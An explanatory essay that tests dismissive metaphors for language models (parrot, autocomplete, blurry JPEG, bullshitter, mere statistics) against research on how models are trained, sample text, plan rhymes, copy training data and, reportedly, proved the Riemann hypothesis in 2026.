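# Parrot, autocomplete, blurry JPEG, bullshitter: dismissive metaphors for language models

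## The five comparisons and how a chatbot is made

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large adjustable calculation, that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a piece of text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing. Since about 2020, when the output of these models became hard to tell from a person's prose, critics have explained them by comparing them to something simpler and less capable. Five of these deflationary metaphors have lasted: the stochastic parrot, autocomplete on steroids, the blurry JPEG of the web, the bullshitter and mere statistics.

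The parrot is probably the best known comparison. The linguist Emily M. Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two co-authors put "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means random) in the title of a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. O'Toole (2022), in *Phrase*, a post to a mailing list on the history of words, credits Bender with coining the term. In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without concern for its truth. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, quoted by Dale (2020) in *GPT-3*, had already called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, "a fluent spouter of bullshit".

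"Mere statistics" has no single author. Dale wrote that only a "fortuitous alignment of its textual statistics" made GPT-3 lean towards the truth. In *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a forum by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers described the model's training as "just analyzing statistics of language".

"Autocomplete on steroids" is the hardest to trace, and it is unclear who said it first. "On steroids" is older than the chatbots and began as praise. Smashing Magazine's *Mobile Auto-Suggest On Steroids* (2011) recommended a better way of suggesting search terms on phones. "Autocomplete" was for a while a plain description of a product. In July 2019 Synced (2019) reported on Deep TabNine, a program that completes programmers' code as they type and that ran on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. The comparison itself dates back at least to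 July 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in a Bloomberg column that GPT-3 was at its core a model "designed to perform autofill" (Cowen, 2020). Axios' *Meet the AI that can write* (2020) was citing the column by 22 July. The exact words "autocomplete on steroids" appear in the headline of Business Reporter's *ChatGPT*, an undated article from the period when the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5.

### From text to chatbot

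Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" The answer is Astana, but the government moved the capital there from Almaty in 1997, named it Astana in 1998, renamed it Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back in 2022. Texts from different years therefore contain different answers, and a model may be trained on all of them.

Software first cuts the question into **tokens**, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A common word such as "capital" is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "Kazakhstan" may be two or three. Every token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model calculates with those numbers.

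What it calculates is always the same kind of thing. Given the tokens so far, it returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a step known as **next-token prediction**. After the words "The capital of Kazakhstan is", a model might give 70 percent to "Astana", 20 percent to "Nur-Sultan" and 10 percent to "Almaty". (The figures are invented, and they treat each name as one token and ignore everything else the sentence could say.)

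These probabilities come from **pretraining**, the first and largest stage of training. A new model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out more or less random, so its first predictions are useless. A training program feeds it existing text and compares each prediction with the token that came next. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If "Astana" came next and the model gave it a probability of 2 percent, the penalty is about 3.9. At 80 percent, it is about 0.2. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to more text. The average penalty is called cross-entropy, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes minimizing it over a very large body of text as the standard objective of pretraining.

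During this stage, nobody tells the model which sentences are true or what a capital is. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was "trained simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Dale puts that at roughly 10 billion tokens, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A year later, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and a training collection of 499 billion tokens. Once training ends, ordinary conversation does not change the parameters.

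A model that has had only pretraining is a **base model**. It makes a poor chatbot because it just continues the text it is given. Given the question about Kazakhstan, it may well produce "What is the capital of Uzbekistan?", since such questions often come in lists. GPT-3 was a base model when it came out, and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, described this effect in the philosophers' forum. If a user opened with "Hi, I'm Sarah and I like science", GPT-3 continued writing as Sarah and praised science. If the opening came from a Bob who thought science was nonsense, it continued writing as Bob.

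**Post-training** turns the base model into an assistant. Developers collect example questions with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. They then train it on human preferences. For ChatGPT, according to Business Reporter, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, people rank them from best to worst, and further training makes the better kind of answer more likely. More recently, developers have added tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass a test. After post-training, the model answers the question about Kazakhstan instead of continuing with another question.

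Post-training alters the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin argues against picturing it as a polite mask over the base model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows the difference between a separate layer and a change to the parameters. In the company's own app, separate filters on its servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. But part of the censorship is in the parameters, so outside groups who wanted a franker version had to retrain or edit the model itself.

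Even a finished assistant produces only probabilities, so a separate piece of software chooses each token, a step called **sampling**. The simplest rule always takes the most likely token. Most chatbots instead draw at random, with the odds weighted by the model's probabilities and often sharpened by a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. With *T* at 0.5, the invented 70, 20 and 10 percent become about 91, 7 and 2. Another common rule, top-*p* sampling, discards the least likely tokens before drawing. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it chooses a special token that marks the end.

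Anyone judging a chatbot by one answer is seeing a single random draw, and a second try may come out differently. Words drawn early in an answer also influence the later ones. If the model draws "Nur-Sultan", it computes every further word with "Nur-Sultan" already in the text, and a confident paragraph about the city of that name is a likely continuation.

### Tools and agents

The product that people use contains more than the model. Each time it calls the model, it assembles a text called the context, which contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. It can also offer the model **tools**, such as search. The model can then write a search request instead of an answer. The surrounding program recognizes the request, runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again.

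Asked for the capital of Kazakhstan, a model whose training text stopped in 2021 would lean towards Nur-Sultan. The same model, with the same parameters, would very probably answer Astana if its context included a news report about the 2022 renaming. Lin cites a test in which adding search results raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49 percent on FreshQA, a set of questions that includes facts which change over time.

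An **agent** is a language model connected to tools so that its output can run programs or act on websites. The model writes an instruction, the software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. The model is still predicting the next token at every step, but its output can now delete a file or send an email. GeneGPT, an early example from genetics, linked a model to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Lin reports that it scored 0.83 on a genomics test, against 0.00 to 0.44 for models without such tools. In 2020, GPT-3 did not look much like an agent to Chalmers, but he thought it might serve as an engine inside many agents, and that those larger systems were perhaps the ones to assess.

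### How a comparison becomes an argument

How people picture a chatbot affects how they use it. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) begins with a teacher at Texas A&M University who, in May 2023, pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It replied that it had, and he failed the students. ChatGPT had no access to its past output and no method for recognizing machine-written text, so its reply was worthless as evidence. The teacher overestimated ChatGPT because he pictured something like a witness with a memory. A dismissive metaphor can mislead people in much the same way, by giving them a picture that makes them underestimate the chatbot.

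George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, whose work Gupta and colleagues draw on, pointed out that English speakers talk about arguments as if they were wars, in which people attack or defend positions and win or lose. They held that such talk also shapes how people argue. The philosopher Donald Schön described metaphor as carrying perspectives from one domain of experience to another. A metaphor can also carry over ideas that don't fit. Teachers explain electric current as water flowing through a pipe, which helps students understand flow but leads some to wonder how the water gets into the wires.

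The argument from comparison has three steps, which the parrot illustrates. A writer first picks a familiar thing, in this case a bird that talks. The writer then maps some of its features onto the language model by saying that both produce human words without grasping what they mean. Bender and her co-authors stated this openly. In the last step, the reader adds other things they know about parrots. A parrot repeats phrases it has heard, it cannot solve a problem that is new to it, and nobody would ask one to run a computer. The reader applies these features to the model too, usually without noticing, although nobody has argued that they fit.

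"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a system that stitches pieces of language together according to probabilities. Such a system can produce sentences nobody has written before, which contradicts the implication that a model, like a parrot, only repeats what it was given. The word "stochastic" was meant to mark this difference, but people remember the noun.

Lin gives a similar history for several of these slogans. The parrot was shorthand for a broad critique of the size of models, the origin of their data and the harms of synthetic text, and the blurry JPEG was an analogy about compression. People then took them out of context and used them as general accounts of what a language model is. The Algorithmic Bridge's *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors*, written in ChatGPT's early period by someone who leans towards the parrot view, goes further and says the parrot phrase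 had become "a symbol—like a flag—not an argument".

Some people accept the description that critics use to dismiss the technology but don't dismiss it themselves. Cowen called GPT-3 autofill but also "surprisingly powerful". Chalmers said that its training just analyzes statistics, but added that doing this really well takes some capacities of general intelligence.

So the description and the inference need separate checks, and three questions are enough to make them. Which part of the system does the image describe? What conclusion does it invite? Does the evidence support that conclusion? For the five images, the answers to the first two are roughly these:

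| Image | Part of the system it describes | Conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete on steroids | How the model produces text | It can only finish sentences |
| Stochastic parrot | What its words refer to | It repeats and understands nothing |
| Blurry JPEG | What it stores from its training text | Its output is a degraded copy |
| Bullshitter | How its output relates to truth | Nothing it writes deserves trust |
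| Mere statistics | What the model is made of | Such a thing cannot reason |

The question about evidence takes the most work to answer, partly because a result may come from a base model, an assistant, an agent, or a person working with one of them. In a medical example Lin gives, a randomized trial in 2024 found that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring, but the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors then scored 82 to 85 percent, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources.

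## Autocomplete: what predicting the next word involves

The autocomplete most people know sits above a phone's keyboard and offers the next word. A simple version needs only a record of which word followed which in earlier messages. Suppose the owner of a phone has sent six messages (all invented): "I am at the station", "I am at the office", "I am at home", "I am late", "Meet me at the station" and "The train is late". For three of the words, the record looks like this:

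| Word just typed | What followed it | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| am | at (3 times), late (1) | 75%, 25% |
| at | the (3), home (1) | 75%, 25% |
| the | station (2), office (1), train (1) | 50%, 25%, 25% |

After "the", the phone suggests "station" first. Even with this small table, the phone can chain its suggestions into a message the owner never sent, such as "Meet me at the office". It can also produce "I am at the train is late", because each suggestion depends only on the word before it.

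Counting longer strings would fix that, but many longer strings never appear in the text being counted. To complete "The capital of Kazakhstan is", the phone needs a row for that exact string of five words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000⁵ such strings, or about 3 × 10²³. GPT-3's whole training collection of 499 billion tokens could contain fewer than one in 600 billion of them, even if every token were a full word and no string appeared twice. Most of the strings are gibberish, but people often phrase things in new ways, and a row with no counts can't predict the next word. The phone can fall back on shorter strings, but the last word of this one is "is", which almost anything could follow.

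A language model calculates the probabilities without such a table. It turns each token into a list of numbers and works from those lists, using the same parameters for every text. Words that occur in similar sentences, such as "Kazakhstan" and "Uzbekistan", get similar lists. A training sentence about the capital of Kazakhstan therefore also improves predictions about the capital of Uzbekistan, at least by making a city's name more likely. This lets a model give sensible probabilities after a sentence that nobody has written before.

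"Autocomplete" names the task of predicting the next word. A phone can do it with a table and a language model does it with billions of parameters, so we can't infer from the task alone what the calculation must involve.

### From the next token to the whole text

A model that gives probabilities for the next token also gives a probability for any complete text. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) states the rule, in which the vertical bar means "given":

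P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

"Autoregressive" means each output becomes part of the next input. With the phone's table, the probability that "I" is followed by "am at the station" is 1 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.28.

The training loss uses the same numbers. It is the average of the −ln *p* penalties over a text:

L = −(1/n) × [ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

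For "am at the station" the penalties are 0, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.69, an average of about 0.32. Their sum, 1.27, is also −ln 0.28, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Lowering the loss token by token therefore raises the probability of the training text as a whole. (The same sum sets how tightly a program could compress the text, which is the starting point of the blurry JPEG comparison.)

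A chatbot that predicts the next word doesn't necessarily produce the most likely text. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 60 percent as the first word of an answer and "Yes" 40 percent. An answer that starts with "The" can continue in ten equally likely ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 6 percent. An answer that starts with "Yes" ends there 90 percent of the time, so "Yes" alone has a probability of 36 percent. Software that always picks the most likely token starts with "The" and misses the most likely answer. According to *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, finding the most probable complete text can be very hard even where each next-token probability is easy to compute.

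### Where the comparison holds

The autocomplete metaphor correctly describes how a typical language model produces text, one token after another. The model can't go back to change an earlier token, so it can only write a correction later in the text.

The comparison also led to a correct prediction about mistakes. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) borrowed a method from biology and cognitive science, studying a system by looking at the problem it developed to solve. Clark's nutcracker, for example, buries thousands of seeds a year and does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried seeds. Because language models developed to predict internet text, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

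They tried eleven such tasks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including sorting words, counting letters, forming acronyms and multiplying. In one of them the model had to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further on. The best known is rot-13, with a shift of thirteen, which people use online to hide spoilers. Anyone who can decode one message in rot-13 can decode them all, whatever they say. To vary the likelihood of the answer, the researchers took ordinary sentences from a news site and swapped in less likely words of the same length, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least likely answers they also shuffled the words. GPT-4's accuracy varied a great deal:

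| Task | Likely or common case | Unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% (ordinary sentence as answer) | 13% (unlikely words as answer) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (ordinary sentence as answer) | 53% (unlikely words as answer) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (usual rules) | 23% (rare variant of the rules) |
| Encode in rot-13 | 21% (ordinary sentence as input) | 11% (unlikely words as input) |

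The wrong answers are often good English. When GPT-4 was asked to decode a message written in a shift cipher of twelve, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which states that P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). Only one message fits a given cipher text, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other message, and P(output) should not matter. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero, so several messages remain candidates, and the one that is more common in English has an advantage. McCoy and colleagues use the rule to describe the problem the network has to solve, and they don't assume that the network computes the two factors. For that reason, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language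 Models* (2025) classes the study as an analysis of what a system computes, which leaves open how it does so.

They asked the models to answer without writing out their working, and they left post-training out of their analysis. They concluded that some cases are harder for a language model than others, but did not claim that it can't do the harder ones.

A year later McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the model wrote out a long chain of thought before each answer. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. It scored 100 percent at making acronyms from the first letters of a list of words, and 99.9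 percent with second letters. But its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was, and on ciphers it ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. On acronyms, where accuracy was nearly equal, it used far more tokens for the second-letter version. And when the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with *i*, the model again did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order.

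All of these systems are old now, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. McCoy and colleagues suggested one way around the problem, which was to let the model run Python code. An agent that writes a short, correct decoding program gets the right message, however odd the message is. Likelihood still affects how well the agent writes the program, but programs for shift ciphers are very common text.

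### Can a predictor plan?

The argument from autocomplete is that a chatbot only finishes the sentence in front of it, one word at a time, so it can't prepare for later words. Rhyming verse is a good test of this, since the last word of a line has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead to it sensibly. A model could improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could choose the rhyme early and write towards it.

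In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model, to see whether it planned ahead. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

A model's inner workings are hard to interpret because each artificial neuron takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model using 30 million **features**, patterns of activity that a person can often label, such as a particular word or a rhyming sound. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others. The resulting diagram is only a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it by strengthening or suppressing the same features in Claude itself and observing how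 the text changed.

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had produced any word of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that it ended in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself. When they inserted a feature for "green", Claude wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but no longer rhymed. In 25 randomly chosen poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" produced a line ending in that word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, the change worked only when made at the line break.

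The words in the middle of the line are better evidence of planning than the last word. The "rabbit" features at the line break also made "like" more probable, several words before "rabbit" appeared, since a comparison is a natural way to introduce a rabbit. Without those features, the model wrote a different middle as well as a different ending.

Training on the next word can teach a model to look ahead. One of the researchers behind *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gave a simple example in a discussion of the paper on LessWrong. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To predict "An" instead of "A", a model needs some information about the word after it. Looking ahead therefore lowers the loss on the next token, so training rewards it. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) cites a theoretical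 result from Blondel and colleagues that next-token training is equivalent to training on whole sequences, and so in principle to training a model to plan them. The paper adds that real models behave in more complicated ways.

The Claude experiment has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their second network missed some features or Claude doesn't always plan. Their method gave satisfying results for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Anthropic says that understanding how Claude processes a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work. Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the plan?* (2026) that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the findings, because the model is proprietary.

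Maar and colleagues tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference to the model's activity at the end of the first line of a new couplet. This changed both the rhymes and the words leading up to them. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues concluded that this kind of planning is universal in language models.

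That is probably too strong. A model might use the first line only when it reaches the rhyme, in which case changing the end of the first line would change the rhyme even without a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore require that an internal representation of a later word both cause the model to produce that word and shape the words before it to fit. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest usually wrote "an" where the next word would be "accountant", and its features for "accountant" helped cause that choice. The two smallest always wrote "a". In couplets, though, even the largest seldom planned far ahead. It began the second line with little preparation and used the first line to produce the rhyme only near the end of the second.

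Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar split among open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The larger models had information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma 3 27B used it there. The other models kept referring back to the rhyming word itself. In a test with five pairs of prompts, Ma and Rui replaced Gemma's internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with another rhyme, and up to 63 percent of the lines switched to that rhyme.

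The smallest models don't seem to plan a rhyme at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, inserted a rhyme word there in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In 703 of 720 samples, the models wrote the word as the first word of the new line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Jacopin treats this as a limit on Anthropic's result rather than a refutation, partly because the available tools differed from Anthropic's and could have missed a plan.

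The studies refute the claim that a next-token predictor can't plan, because at least two models do so in some poems. The studies don't show that planning is general or reaches very far ahead, and they suggest that it depends on a model's size and family. Larger models may plan too. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, and for the carrot couplet the text showed Claude Opus 4.6 preparing "rabbit" in advance. But another language model writes that text, so it is weaker evidence than a line that changes when researchers alter the features.

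Besides planning internally, a reasoning model can write its plan into the context, so it needs much less internal foresight. This may help, because internal foresight seems limited. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how much of a chain of thought researchers could predict from a model's internal state. For the next two steps, the right token was among the top five guesses more than half the time, but the study found no precise plan for the whole chain at its start.

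### Is an assistant still a next-token predictor?

The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks the description has been out of date for some time. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Piper objects to an article in *The Atlantic* that said chatbots write by statistically guessing the next word, and calls such claims misinformation. As a demonstration, Piper installed the base model of GPT-2 on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued with a muddled passage about the first president "to resign under fire", who then entered Congress in 1887. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter" to the question, the model treated the instruction as more text to continue and produced a story about a Mrs. Taylor and a letter of 1881.

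A current assistant given the same instruction wrote a poem that began "In eighteen eighty, Rutherford B. Hayes". That is the right president, although Claude found fault with the meter when Piper asked for a critique. Claude had also installed GPT-2 in under five minutes, after Piper described the problem in a few sentences.

The demonstration only weakly supports Piper's further claim that almost all of the intelligent behavior comes from work done after pretraining. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny, as Piper concedes, so the comparison mixes the effect of post-training with that of seven years of larger and better models. A capable base model will often answer questions if they are preceded by the right text, such as a few lines of dialogue between a user and a knowledgeable machine. A fairer test would compare a base model with the assistant its developer made from it.

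Piper also asks how a system that can only produce the most likely word can write a deliberately surprising sentence on request. This argument doesn't work, because the probabilities depend on everything in the context, and a surprising sentence is likely after a request for one.

A reader replied under the article that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production. Post-training shifts the probabilities, the reader wrote, but nearly all the information is already in the base model. Rob Mealey, who works in machine learning, makes much the same point in *Autocomplete is enough of a miracle*, writing that models do next-token prediction "in every context they are deployed". Mealey doesn't mean this as an insult, and considers language models part of the same family as spellcheck and autocomplete, wonderful inventions that help people write who otherwise couldn't.

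The two sides largely mean different things by "next-token predictor". The term can describe the form of a model's output, the objective it was trained on, or the procedure it learned for meeting that objective.

Mealey and the reader are right that the output is still a set of next-token probabilities, and Lin agrees. But we can infer very little from the form of an output about how a system produces it. Chess programs also make one move at a time, and some look many moves ahead before choosing each one.

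Piper has the better case on the training objective. Pretraining and training on example answers both reward the model for matching existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and receives a score for it, so it is no longer predicting any text, although it is still called a predictor. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the change as maximizing reward instead of only minimizing prediction error. After such training, a probability of 80 percent for some token is closer to a rule for what to write in order to score well, and no longer estimates how often human authors would write that token at that point.

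This may affect planning too. If the model wrongly favors "a" before "accountant" during pretraining, the real text supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. A model that learns from its own answers has to continue from its mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that this kind of training therefore encourages planning more than pretraining does, but they didn't test this.

The form of a model's output and its training objective don't show what procedure it has learned. Piper is right that "it just predicts the next word" doesn't describe that procedure, and the reader is right that much of it may already be present in the base model. Researchers have to investigate each case, as they did with the rabbit. So far, they have found that the same kind of training produced both features that prepare a rhyme a line in advance and a habit of decoding ciphers into whatever sounds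 most like English.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan still recommends keeping next-token prediction in mind, because people bring to a chatbot the instincts they have formed over a lifetime of talking to other people, and these can lead them to expect too much or too little of it. Someone who asks the bare model who first walked on the Moon is in effect asking which words tend to follow that question in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. But "the Shire" is an equally good answer to the question of where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, and nothing in the task of prediction marks one as history and the other as fiction.

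Shanahan separates the bare model from the larger system around it and doesn't argue that the larger system could never reason or hold beliefs. The argument also allows for complicated mechanisms inside the model, which training may well produce if they improve the predictions. Shanahan says the argument applies even to a model further trained on human feedback. That seems doubtful for a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning, because its probabilities no longer describe human writing alone.

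The autocomplete comparison is still useful as practical advice. A reader who remembers that a chatbot predicts words will check unusual names and figures in its answer first, because those are where a more common word is most likely to have replaced the right one.

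## The parrot: repetition and words without meaning

A parrot can only repeat or rearrange what it has heard, and it doesn't know what the words are about, so it may say "good morning" at midnight. Critics who call a language model a stochastic parrot say that it likewise only repeats and recombines its training text, and that its words refer to nothing because it learned from the form of text alone and never encountered the things the text describes.

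Repeating other people's words and not meaning what one says are separate shortcomings, and a speaker can have either without the other. For example, a program that draws random words from a dictionary writes new sentences but means nothing by them, whereas someone reciting an old prayer adds no words of her own but may mean every one. So evidence that language models write new things doesn't settle whether they mean anything by them.

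### How much of the text is new

Researchers usually measure repetition by splitting a generated text into n-grams (strings of *n* consecutive words or tokens) and searching the training data for each one. This requires access to the training data, so they can use the method on very few commercial chatbots.

Thomas McCoy, who later ran the cipher tests on GPT-4, used this method with Smolensky and other colleagues in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021). They gave GPT-2 and three smaller models trained on Wikipedia articles the openings of 1,000 texts, and compared each model's continuations with the ones people had written. Only 2 to 3 percent of the smaller models' word pairs were new, compared with 6 percent in the human text. But beyond six words, the models' strings were new more often than the human ones. In one of the smaller models, 74 percent of the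 sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. GPT-2 also coined words, such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness".

The same models sometimes copied at length. GPT-2 produced several passages of over 1,000 words that were in its training data. The Wikipedia collection contained 159 articles about a single annual rowing race, many with the same sentences, and all three smaller models reproduced one 100-word passage that occurs there 56 times. (Under some conditions, models can reproduce much of a book, which bears more on what they store.)

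Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, repeated the measurement on a much larger scale. They had Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, write 500 texts of 1,000 tokens each, then searched its 334 billion tokens of training data for every string in those texts. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the training data was collected.

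| Length of string | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Here the model copied long strings more often than people did. Many of the copied strings were software licenses and standard lines of code, which programmers paste too. One 64-token piece of a license occurs about 45,000 times in the training data. The amount of copying also depended a lot on sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, which favors likely tokens, only 71 percent of the ten-token strings were new. Larger models copied more than smaller ones.

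A weakness of counting strings is that a paraphrase counts as new. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared meanings instead. They turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and searched the whole training collection for the closest match to each generated passage. They divided the similarity of each match by the typical similarity for human writing that was not in the collection. A score of 1 means that the model's text is as close to its training data as a person's text would be.

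SmolLM, a family of small open models, scored about 1 when it continued a long human text. A newer version was slightly less original. Both stayed closer to their training data when they had no text to continue, and Davydov and colleagues found reuse over much longer stretches than earlier studies had. Training the models to follow instructions made their output more original. But the largest has 1.7 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-2, so current assistants may score differently.

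Nonsense can be original too, so Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combined the share of new n-grams with a quality grade from GPT-4o. They used the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. When the open model OLMo wrote single lines of poetry, 41 percent of its five-grams were new as a base model and 71 percent after post-training, while its quality rose from 0.39 to 0.62. Lines by humans scored 36 percent and 0.63, though some of them were probably already on the web, which would lower their originality score. On puzzles that call for an inventive use of ordinary objects, the post-trained model scored 0.62 for quality and people scored 0.91.

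The training data of commercial models is unknown, so researchers have to compare the models' output with the public web instead. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on ordinary requests, models reproduce moderately long strings from the web more often than people do. In the most extreme cases, nearly all of an answer matched existing text, often in snippets from several sources. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) scored writing by how little of it matches text on the web, and people scored 52 percent higher than models in fiction, 31 percent higher in poetry and 115 percent higher in speeches.

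The claim that a model only repeats is false, then, even for GPT-2. There is decent evidence for the weaker claim that models have reused more existing wording than human writers do. The claim that they only *recombine* is harder to test, because nearly every English sentence recombines known words in known patterns. It is a criticism only if it means that the recombination is shallow. Counting strings can't show whether it is, so a hard problem with a checkable answer is a better test.

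### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, stated by the mathematician Bernhard Riemann in 1859, in its simplest form concerns how far the prime numbers stray from their average pattern. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime. Adding up these odds gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count, which for a million is 1,000.

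On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof.

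The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the news under an ironic title (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). So many readers took offense on the models' behalf that he added a note explaining the joke.

The joke's serious point is that the model could not have repeated a proof from its training data, because nobody had published one. Shuffling fragments of existing proofs at random would not have worked either, because the checker rejects any proof with a wrong step.

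It may still be a recombination of known ideas, as an earlier AI proof was. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists who worked through the proof found no new concepts in it. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would need new concepts. If this is recombination, recombination can settle questions that experts had failed to answer for generations, and the word is a much weaker insult.

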